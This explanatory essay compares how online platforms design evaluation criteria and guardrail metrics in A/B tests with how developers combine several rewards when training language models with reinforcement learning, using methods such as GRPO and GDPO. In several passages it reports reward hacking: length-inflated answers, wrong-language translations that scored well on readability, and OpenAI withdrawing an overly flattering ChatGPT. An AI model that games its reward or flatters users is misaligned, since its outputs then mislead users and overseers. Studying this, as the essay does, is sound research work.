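# Designing composite objectives and guardrail metrics for reinforcement learning on language models: what A/B testing teaches

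## Online experiments and reinforcement learning: the common problem

In an A/B test, a firm randomly gives some users of a live product a changed version (the treatment), leaves the others with the existing one (the control), and compares what the two groups do. Search engines, online shops, streaming services and social networks run these tests to decide which changes to keep. Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and solves problems.

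Designers of online experiments and of reinforcement learning rewards both care about outcomes that are slow, expensive or impossible to measure at the moment of choice, such as whether people will still find a product worth using next year or whether an answer really helped. They therefore measure a proxy and keep whatever scores well on it. This can harm the outcomes they care about, and firms that run A/B tests have built tools to limit that harm. How far those tools carry over to reward design is an open question.

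### How an A/B test works

Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give an example from Microsoft's search engine Bing. A team wanted to let advertisers add links to their adverts that took users straight to the relevant part of the advertiser's site. Software randomly assigned each user to the old or new layout and kept them on it at every later visit.

Online experiments can show cause and effect mainly because they assign users at random. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, but only because heavy users see more errors and also cancel less. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of heavy users in both groups, so a difference in behaviour that is too large to be due to chance must come from the change. Both versions run over the same dates, so a holiday affects both groups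 alike.

The analyst then computes the treatment effect, which for any metric is the average in the treatment group minus the average in the control group:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{X}_B - \bar{X}_A$$

Because users differ, two groups would show slightly different averages even if they saw identical pages. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

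where *s* is the standard deviation between users and *n* is the number of users in the group. Suppose each group has 100,000 users, who make 5 visits on average over two weeks with a standard deviation of 6. The standard error is about 0.027 visits. A 95% confidence interval, the range that would contain the true effect in 95 of 100 repeated experiments, extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, or roughly 1% of the average. A real gain of half a percent would usually disappear in the noise, and halving the standard error takes four times as many users.

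Finally, the team decides whether to launch. It usually ships the change if the whole interval lies on the good side of zero and nothing important has become worse. Bing required higher revenue per user without harm to its main user engagement metrics. The new links raised revenue but worsened the user metrics and slowed the page, probably because they took up more vertical space. The team compensated by showing fewer adverts per search on average, and the feature then brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users. Such tests are worthwhile because people are poor at predicting which ideas will work. At Microsoft, only about a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve.

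### Why the tests are short

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts from three days to three months, and in an earlier survey of 13 organisations, most lasted two weeks or less. Yet these platforms judge themselves on outcomes they track quarterly or yearly.

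The practical burden of running long tests explains part of the gap. Experiments compete for users, engineers have to maintain two versions of the product for as long as the test runs, and one group goes without the better version. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) also describes long-term outcomes as delayed, slow to move and inherently noisy, so even a long test may not show which version is better.

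Firms therefore extrapolate from short-term data. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as predicting how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily active users in six months, given a week of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. They add that small changes to a chatbot's language model or system prompt may pose a similar problem.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

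A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, and repeats. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule for choosing outputs. Textbook reinforcement learning deals with long chains of actions, such as a thermostat switching a heater on and off as the room warms and cools. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual set-up for language models is simpler, because the model gives one complete answer to a prompt and receives one score for it.

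The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings of one such loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a model named R1-Zero, each step took 32 questions from mathematics, coding and logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. Since the model draws its tokens at random, the 16 answers differ. A program scored all 512. The training procedure then converted the scores into advantages, by comparing each answer with the other answers to the same question:

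$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer scores 1 (ignoring formatting, which matters less), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 15 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets an advantage of only +0.26, because its score is barely above the mean.

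The procedure then adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage become less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving a probability far from its previous value. The loop then repeats with new questions and the updated model. DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps, scoring about 5.3 million answers, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

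Most implementations that train on human preferences include a further term, the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the output and π for the policy, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}), \qquad D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y|x)\big]$$

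The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. It grows when the trained model often produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from the reference. DeepSeek set it very low, at 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed in total. The penalty is also the same for a change that makes answers better as for an equally large change that makes them worse.

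### Where the scores come from

Human preference is the classic source of reward. Paid labellers compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe Lambert treats as the foundation of the field. For general questions, DeepSeek used one of its earlier models instead of people to compare pairs of answers, and trained a reward model on 66,000 of those pairs.

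Rules and tests can score a model's answers without a judge. If a mathematics problem has one correct result, a program can compare it with the model's final answer. If the task is to write code, a program can run the code against test cases. Users' reactions are another possible source of reward, because when users regenerate an answer, close the tab or type something angry, their reaction carries information about the answer they just read.

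None of these scores measures exactly what the developer wants. A model can reach a correct final number through faulty reasoning, and code can pass every test but still fail on an untested case. Preference training assumes that labellers' choices in a controlled setting match what users will want later. That is a substantial assumption, and Lambert expects even a nearly perfectly trained reward model to be at best correlated with performance in use. Developers commonly add several such scores together, which spreads the risk of relying on any one of them but does not remove it.

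### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities.

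*Embedded Agency* (2019) sorts the ways this collapse can happen into four kinds. The mildest needs only an imperfect correlation. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggests. Similarly, a firm that launches the tests with the largest measured gains will find that some of those gains were luck. The second kind occurs when selection reaches cases unlike any in which the correlation held. The third occurs when the proxy and the goal share a cause but the proxy does not produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it yields longer answers that are no better. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar case from the platforms, where activity on day 7 may predict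 activity on day 60 in past experiments but stop doing so once a team starts sending a notification every seven days. The fourth kind is deliberate manipulation of the proxy.

Taken literally, though, Goodhart's law is too strong. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising a proxy at first improves the true objective, and does harm only after the correlation between them breaks down. With some proxies, the true objective never starts to fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, the goal plus an error, and represent optimisation as selecting cases where *M* exceeds a rising threshold. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising with the threshold. If the error is also independent of the goal and has half its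 variance, each extra unit of threshold adds about two-thirds of a unit to the expected goal. They call this case benign because the expected goal keeps rising even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero.

They then construct an opposite case, in which the error is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The expected value of the goal then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. The two cases differ in how rare, extreme errors behave and how those errors relate to the goal. A correlation measured on ordinary examples before optimisation reveals little about either.

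Both practices offer examples of the harmful kind. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that a firm that judged tests by two-week profit could approve almost any price rise and lose the customers later. When DeepSeek trained a model against its reward model for helpfulness, the reward went up while performance on competitive programming problems went down. The company responded by limiting preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training. More data of the same sort would not necessarily have fixed the problem, because the model really had become better at earning the reward.

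### The tools and their possible counterparts

Firms have four main defences against misleading short-term metrics. They judge a test by an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), a single metric, often built from several, which they believe "to causally impact long-term objectives" (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020, *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*). They watch guardrail metrics, which need not improve but must not worsen by more than a stated margin. They keep a holdout group of users on an older version for months. They also check their surrogates, the short-term proxies from which they estimate long-term effects, against experiments that ran long enough to measure those effects. Each defence has a plausible counterpart in reward design.

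| A/B testing | Nearest counterpart in reinforcement learning | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OEC | Composite reward: one training signal built from several rewards | Whether weights that serve for comparing two versions also serve as a training target |
| Guardrail metric | Constraint during training, or a check before release | Whether a limit on average harm catches rare, severe failures |
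| Holdout group | Delayed evaluation of the trained model's effects on users | Whether a comparable group without the new model exists |
| Surrogate validation | Reward-model validation against fresh human judgements | Whether agreement on today's outputs lasts once training has changed them |

The items in each row serve similar purposes but work quite differently. An A/B test measures a change's average effect on thousands of people, and a team that can weigh other considerations then decides whether to launch it. A reward is a score on a piece of text, often with no user involved, and training uses it directly to update the model's weights. The team also chooses among a few versions that people have built, whereas training searches an enormous range of possible outputs for whatever raises the score.

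The closest thing to a control group inside the training loop is the average reward, which the training procedure subtracts from each answer's reward to obtain the advantage. But this only compares a policy's answers with one another. A developer needs a separate experiment to learn whether users would be better off with the updated model than with the old one. A firm with a chatbot can run an A/B test with the newly trained model as the treatment.

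## How firms build an overall evaluation criterion

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that gave some users very poor search results. Those users made over 10% more distinct queries each, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Microsoft executives' top long-term goals for Bing were a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. A team that judged experiments by those two measures would have concluded that it should make search results worse.

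Both gains came from users' frustration. People who did not find what they wanted rephrased their queries, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked more relevant beside bad results. A two-week experiment would record the extra earnings but miss most of the departures, which would come later, as they can after a price rise.

### Which part of the number should rise

To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's monthly count of distinct queries into three factors:

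$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

Users per month cannot serve as a criterion in an A/B test, because the team decides how many users go into each group. If it splits them evenly, the groups stay about the same size whether the change is good or bad, and a large difference in size usually points to a bug. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better search engine will eventually attract more users, but the experiment cannot measure that effect.

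Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine gets people to their answer quickly. People who give up also stop typing queries, so a fall is an improvement only if they found the answer. Queries per task would be a better measure, but Bing had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

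The total number of queries can rise while both of its factors, sessions per person and queries per session, get worse. Suppose people average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. If bad results push queries per session up to 2.3 and sessions down to 9.8, the total rises to 22.5, an apparent gain of almost 13%.

*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) later tested this reasoning against Bing's past experiments. For each of more than 100 experiments, a panel of analysts and the experiment's owner judged whether the change had been good or bad for users, drawing on user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. Queries per session and the click rate on adverts both matched the panel's judgments better when a fall, rather than a rise, counted as good. Both executive goals therefore had a component that tended to fall when search improved.

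### What a criterion has to satisfy

An OEC has to be measurable during the experiment, and the firm has to believe that raising it causes the long-term outcome. These conditions are hard to meet together. Kohavi and colleagues use a customer's lifetime value to the firm as their guiding principle, but a two-week experiment is too short to measure it. Even the share of users who are active each month is too slow, because a team would have to run a test for months to compute it. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* recommends faster stand-ins, such as days active per user or sessions per user.

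Those stand-ins may still be too insensitive to show whether a change worked. The width of the confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{CV}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of users and *CV*, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation between users divided by the mean. For most metrics a longer test brings in more users and narrows the interval. With sessions per user, the longer the test runs, the more heavy and light users diverge, so *CV* grows about as fast as √*n*. Kohavi and colleagues found that the ratio changed by less than 10% over 31 days. A team that wants a more precise answer on this metric has to put more users into the test each day.

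A precise metric can also be insensitive, if the changes that teams make rarely affect it. Deng and Shi (2016), in *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments*, name sensitivity and directionality as the two fundamental qualities of OEC. Microsoft's *Beyond Power Analysis* sets out how they split sensitivity into two parts:

$$P(\text{detect an effect}) = P(H_1) \times P(p < 0.05 \mid H_1)$$

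*H*₁ is the hypothesis that the change affects the metric. The first term is how often that happens, and the second is statistical power, the chance that the test detects the effect when it does. The developers of Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program, had a metric called Time in App with high power. In a one-week test on all users, they could detect a change of 0.3%, which they thought their features could plausibly achieve. But when they looked at past tests in which other metrics, such as chats and calls, indicated a real effect, Time in App had shown a significant change in almost none of them.

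Sessions per user has the same weakness. Dmitriev and Wu scored each metric by the share of labelled experiments in which it moved significantly and in the direction that the panel's verdict implied. Sessions per user came last among the common search metrics. If people's need for web search is roughly constant, they will start more sessions on Bing only if they move searches from a rival, and few changes persuade many people to do that within two weeks. *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* concludes that such metrics are hard to improve but easy to damage in a mature product, so they are poor measures of success but good guardrails. This differs considerably from the 2012 paper, which called sessions per user the key metric to increase.

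Analysts can make a metric more sensitive by limiting the influence of extreme users. Dmitriev and Wu cite earlier work in which counting at most $10 of revenue per user let analysts detect changes 30% smaller with the same number of users. The Teams developers replaced Time in App with the logarithm of a capped version. Such adjustments also change how much each user's behaviour affects the metric. With the usual transformation, log(1 + *x*), an extra ten minutes from someone who spends ten minutes in the app adds about eight times as much to the metric as an extra ten minutes from someone who spends two hours there. A firm may well want to give heavy users less weight, but it should recognise that it is making that choice.

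A metric has directionality if a rise in it is consistently good or consistently bad. Click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times a link appears, fails this test because it can rise when the link appears less often. Small changes to a metric's definition can help a great deal. Bing measured how long users took to click on a result, then tried counting only clicks after which they stayed away from the search page for at least 30 seconds. Dmitriev and Wu report that this nearly doubled the metric's sensitivity and tripled its agreement with the panel. A metric built on long clicks still misses some successes, such as when someone searches for the time in Rome and reads it at the top of the page without clicking.

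Finally, a criterion should be hard to game. An earlier paper that Kohavi and colleagues cite warns against any OEC on which a team can easily beat the control by doing something clearly wrong for the business. Revenue alone is such a criterion, because a team can raise it by covering the page with adverts. Teams can also be misled without intending any harm. Dmitriev and Wu describe teams that are tempted to declare success when more people click on their own feature, although most of those clicks usually come at the expense of other parts of the page. An OEC that covers the whole page removes that temptation, but it is less sensitive, because moving clicks around the page is much easier than increasing their total.

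### Weights as exchange rates

No single metric does well on all these counts, so firms often combine several. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation* (2020), suggest that a search engine's OEC could draw on usage, relevance and advertising revenue. The simplest way to combine metrics is to put them on a common scale, multiply each by a weight and add them up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, d_k \, \frac{\Delta_k}{s_k}$$

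Here Δ is the measured effect on metric *k*, *s* is the scale that makes metrics comparable, *d* is +1 if a rise is good and −1 if a fall is good, and *w* is the weight. A reasonable choice for *s* is the typical size of effects on that metric in past experiments.

Take an invented test of a new layout for a search page, and ignore statistical noise for the moment.

| Metric | Effect | Typical effect | Normalised | Weight | Contribution |
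|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | −0.1% | 0.1% | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Revenue per user | +2% | 1% | +2 | 2 | +4 |
| Time to a successful click | −0.5% | 1% | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| **Score** | | | | | **+0.5** |

The score is positive, so the team launches the layout. If the weight on sessions were 5 instead of 4, the score would be −0.5 and the team would reject it.

The weights determine how much extra revenue the firm requires in exchange for lost sessions. With weights of 4 on sessions and 2 on revenue, one typical effect on sessions is worth two typical effects on revenue, so the firm will give up 0.1% of sessions for anything over 2% more revenue. The layout narrowly passes because it offers 2% more revenue plus a time saving worth another 0.25%. If the weight on sessions were 5, the firm would require more than 2.5%, and the layout would fail. The scale *s* also affects this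 tradeoff. If an analyst set the typical revenue effect at 2% instead of 1%, revenue would contribute only +2 and the score would drop to −1.5, even with the original weights.

Noise makes the problem worse, especially for a metric like sessions per user. In the previous section's example, with 100,000 users in each group, the confidence interval for visits per user was about ±1%. If sessions per user is equally noisy, its interval is ±10 times the typical effect, and a weight of 4 turns that into ±40 points on the score. A result of +0.5 could not then be distinguished from zero. An analyst can calculate the interval for the whole score by computing the weighted sum for each user and treating it as one metric, but the noise from a heavily weighted component will still hide changes in the others.

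Fixed weights can also go badly wrong when effects are large. Under the first set of weights, the 30% revenue gain from Bing's bug would have added 60 points. Ignoring the time to a successful click, sessions per user would have had to fall by 1.5% to cancel that gain, and they might not have fallen that far in two weeks. Someone who accepts 2% more revenue for 0.1% fewer sessions might not accept 30% more revenue for 1.5% fewer sessions. Kohavi and colleagues therefore advise against using revenue per user as an OEC without other constraints.

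People can also step in when a number looks wrong. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening advert headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recount that within hours of the test's start, an automatic alert reported that revenue was too high, usually a sign of a serious bug such as counting sales twice. This time the 12% gain was real. It was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and repeated tests found no significant harm to the main user-experience metrics. The headline change was the best revenue idea in Bing's history, but the buggy search results had raised revenue by more than twice as much, so only the user metrics could separate the good change from the bad one.

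Firms mostly set the weights in an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) by judgement. In *The Lifecycle of Developing Overall Evaluation Criterion in AB Testing*, Liu and Liu (2022) set out four steps for designing an OEC, using Netflix's messages to its members as a case study in combining several key metrics into one. In a post about a 2023 conference, Netflix asked whether an hour of gaming should equal an hour of streaming. Its staff had built an OEC that weights different kinds of engagement to serve one overall objective. Although both activities are measured in hours, the firm still has to decide what each hour is worth to its members and to itself. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) describes how to learn the weights from past experiments with known verdicts instead.

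### One metric or several

Kohavi, Tang and Xu strongly recommend a single criterion, possibly a weighted combination of metrics, though not everyone agrees that a firm should combine its metrics. Kohavi and co-authors argue, in a passage quoted in Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?*, that a single metric "forces trade-offs to be made once for multiple experiments". Without one, a team whose test raised revenue and lowered engagement could argue that revenue mattered more this time, and the next team could argue the opposite. With enough metrics to choose from, a team could find an improvement in nearly every test.

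Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain why Spotify chose not to rely on an overall evaluation criterion (OEC). They argue that a good OEC takes prolonged research and strong agreement within the organisation, that a firm with diverse businesses may need more than one, and that experimenters can struggle to understand results from a complicated formula. They add that an OEC usually leaves out some of the metrics that must not get worse, along with checks on whether the experiment itself worked.

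Spotify instead gives each metric a role and applies a written rule to the results. In one of its examples, a team wants to increase the minutes of music people play, which is the success metric. Podcast minutes are a guardrail, in case people swap podcasts for music, and the team uses a non-inferiority test to rule out a loss larger than a stated margin. The team also checks whether music minutes, podcast minutes or the share of users with a crash have become significantly worse, and whether the two groups have the expected sizes.

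A written rule addresses much of the concern about picking favourable results. If a team has five independent success metrics and needs only one to improve, testing each at a 5% false-positive rate gives a useless change about a 23% chance of passing. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error rate by the number of success metrics, so each of the five has to pass at 1%. This makes each test less sensitive. Their framework can also leave the choice of success metrics entirely to the team, so two teams can follow the same rule while moving the product toward different goals.

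A firm with a single OEC can still examine its parts to see why a result changed, so this advantage does not favour either side much. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend computing hundreds of metrics for insight but making the decision on the OEC. *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* advises splitting a complex metric into components, such as an app's crash rate by error code. With this many metrics, analysts have to allow for false alarms, because about ten of every 200 unaffected metrics will appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

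Disagreement about weights is a better reason to keep metrics separate, but separate metrics still involve trade-offs. Suppose Spotify's podcast margin were 1%. A change that reduced podcast minutes by 1.5% would fail even if music minutes rose by 10%. A clear loss of 0.5% would also fail, despite being within the margin, because Spotify separately checks for significant deterioration. But a change with an estimated loss of 0.3%, give or take 0.4%, could pass with a tiny but significant gain in music, because the test would have ruled out a loss of 1% without showing that there was any loss. In effect, the rule ignores a loss that small and uncertain, but it doesn't let even a very large gain elsewhere outweigh a clear loss of podcast minutes, as a weighted sum could. Managers may find it easier to agree on such a limit than on how many minutes of music a minute of podcasts is worth. But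 a weighted sum would count the 0.3% loss, while under Spotify's rule a series of such losses, each too small to detect, could add up to a large one.

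## How several rewards are combined in training

Developers usually multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results, as many firms do with metrics. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write Python programs using the sum of seven rewards. A program earned 0.60 for passing all its tests, 0.25 for running without errors, up to 0.30 for resembling a reference solution and up to 0.20 for running faster than that solution. Correct formatting, valid syntax and successful compilation earned 0.05 each.

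When two finished programs are compared, these weights make passing the tests worth twice as much as a perfect resemblance to the reference. In training, the effect of a weight also depends on which outputs the model produces, because the procedure learns only from differences in reward among them. If the model writes 16 programs for a hard problem and every one fails some test, none of them earns the 0.60, and passing the tests has no influence on that update however large its weight. The update then favours whichever programs ran or looked more like the reference.

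### Effective weights

The standard way to compute advantages from such a sum is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. With several rewards, it makes the same comparison as before, but on the weighted totals of the *G* outputs to a prompt:

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

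where *r* is output *i*'s score on reward *k* and *w* is that reward's weight. Subtracting the mean cancels whatever the outputs have in common, so a reward's pull on training depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group.

Suppose a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and formatting a weight of 0.1. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 within the group, helpfulness contributes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 to the spread of the totals. If formatting scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, formatting contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it steers training more despite its smaller weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for large groups. When the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its contribution divided by the standard deviation of the total. In this example,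 the correlation is 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.82 for formatting.

An analyst building an OEC can avoid the problem by dividing each effect by its typical size before applying the weights. GRPO adds the rewards before dividing, so the imbalance is already in the total. The spread of each reward also changes as the model learns, so its effective weight drifts even if the weight in the code doesn't. After withdrawing an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI said that new reward signals had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

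Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Chinese, adding one reward for accuracy to another for readability. Text in the wrong language could still score well for readability, and the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after it. When the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation before adding, the share was 5.6% after training.

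They also tried repairing the reward itself by heavily penalizing text that was not in Chinese, which brought the share down to 1.2% under ordinary GRPO. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's about 72% of the time with either fix and 74% with both, so rebalancing and repair were close substitutes here. In a Japanese version of the task, setting each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance from older data also prevented the problem. This is similar to how an analyst uses typical effect sizes, and it has the same weakness, since the figures may not suit new data.

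### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also discard information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one output has a total of 0 and the other a total of 1, their advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, give the same advantages. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1. Dividing by *n*, as in the DeepSeek figures earlier, would give ±1 each time.) With only two outputs, the advantages reflect only which one scored higher, so an output that beats the other on both rewards gets no more reinforcement than one that beats it on a single reward.

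Their remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and only then adds:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

With equal weights, an output that wins on both rewards now gets an advantage of +1.4142, and one that wins on a single reward gets +0.7071. A last step rescales the advantages across the batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without that step, training sometimes failed to converge.

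Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. For tool calling, they used 4,000 requests to train models to pick the right function and fill in its arguments, with one reward for correctness and another for following a set format. For mathematics, they used 40,000 competition problems and rewarded right answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. For code, they used 24,000 problems and rewarded the share of tests passed, code that ran without errors, and short answers that passed every test.

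| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
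| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Answers over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

On AIME 2024, the hard mathematics competition on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO did. All three models were still less accurate than before training, probably because they had relied on long reasoning that the length reward discouraged. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO kept to the length limit more often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in 10.

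Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler change, leaving out GRPO's division, so that totals of 0 and 2 give ±1 and totals of 0 and 1 give ±0.5. In their tool-calling experiment with the 1.5B model, the model never learned the required format, scoring 0% on it in all five runs.

Later tests of GDPO have had mixed results. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained the same two Qwen models on the same tool-calling data and used a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO beat GRPO by 1.3 percentage points with the smaller model and lost by 0.7 with the larger. In the code experiments of Hu and colleagues, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other at three model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, tried four variants of GDPO, and none beat a simpler design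 that rewards minor goals only when the answer is correct.

### Easy rewards and conditions

In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the smallest DeepSeek model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its accuracy dropped. A model can shorten almost any answer, but it learns to solve harder problems only gradually. Accuracy later recovered, more so under GDPO.

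Giving length a smaller weight can have little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 with DeepSeek-R1-7B, the share of AIME answers over the limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. GRPO can also cancel a change of weight entirely. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they differ only in length, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight, so 0.25 produces the same advantages as 1.

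Changing what earns the reward works better. The developer pays the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold *t*:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If correctness and brevity are each worth one point and the points are simply added, a short wrong answer ties with a long right one. When only correct answers can earn the brevity point, a wrong answer gets nothing, a long right answer gets one point and a short right answer gets two.

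With this condition, GDPO raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training. The share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO gained less, reaching 53.3% accuracy with 29.2% of answers over the limit. Changing the weights also began to have the intended effect. The share of long answers rose steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.25.

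The condition removes all pressure for brevity on questions the model never gets right, which may explain why more of the answers to hard AIME questions ran long. It also makes training depend heavily on the correctness check, because a wrong answer that passes the check receives both rewards.

### Changing the weights during training

Normalising each reward separately can amplify noise once the model has nearly mastered one of them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) includes a proof that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise in the update. The minimum expected squared error for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so if the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the noise stays the same, that minimum rises a hundredfold. The proof concerns GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. Because GDPO divides by the standard deviation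 of each reward, a single nearly constant reward is enough to amplify noise. In an example from He and colleagues, random fluctuations of ±0.05 in a mastered reward become ±1.41 after normalisation, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real difference in the other reward.

Rare failures get a similar boost. In an invented group of 16 answers, 8 are right and 15 are well formatted, and the badly formatted one is right. With equal weights, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.88, the same as each wrong answer. GDPO gives it −2.87 and each wrong answer −0.74, so training would push against the right answer almost four times as hard as against a wrong one.

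He and colleagues propose stage-aware weights, which depend on how much each reward still varies. They compute the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, over all outputs in a batch, and make each reward's weight proportional to it:

$$w_k = n\, \frac{CV_k}{\sum_l CV_l}, \qquad CV_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

where *n* is the number of rewards. When nearly every output earns a reward, its standard deviation is small compared with its mean and its weight drops.

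Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, base the weight on how much room for improvement remains:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

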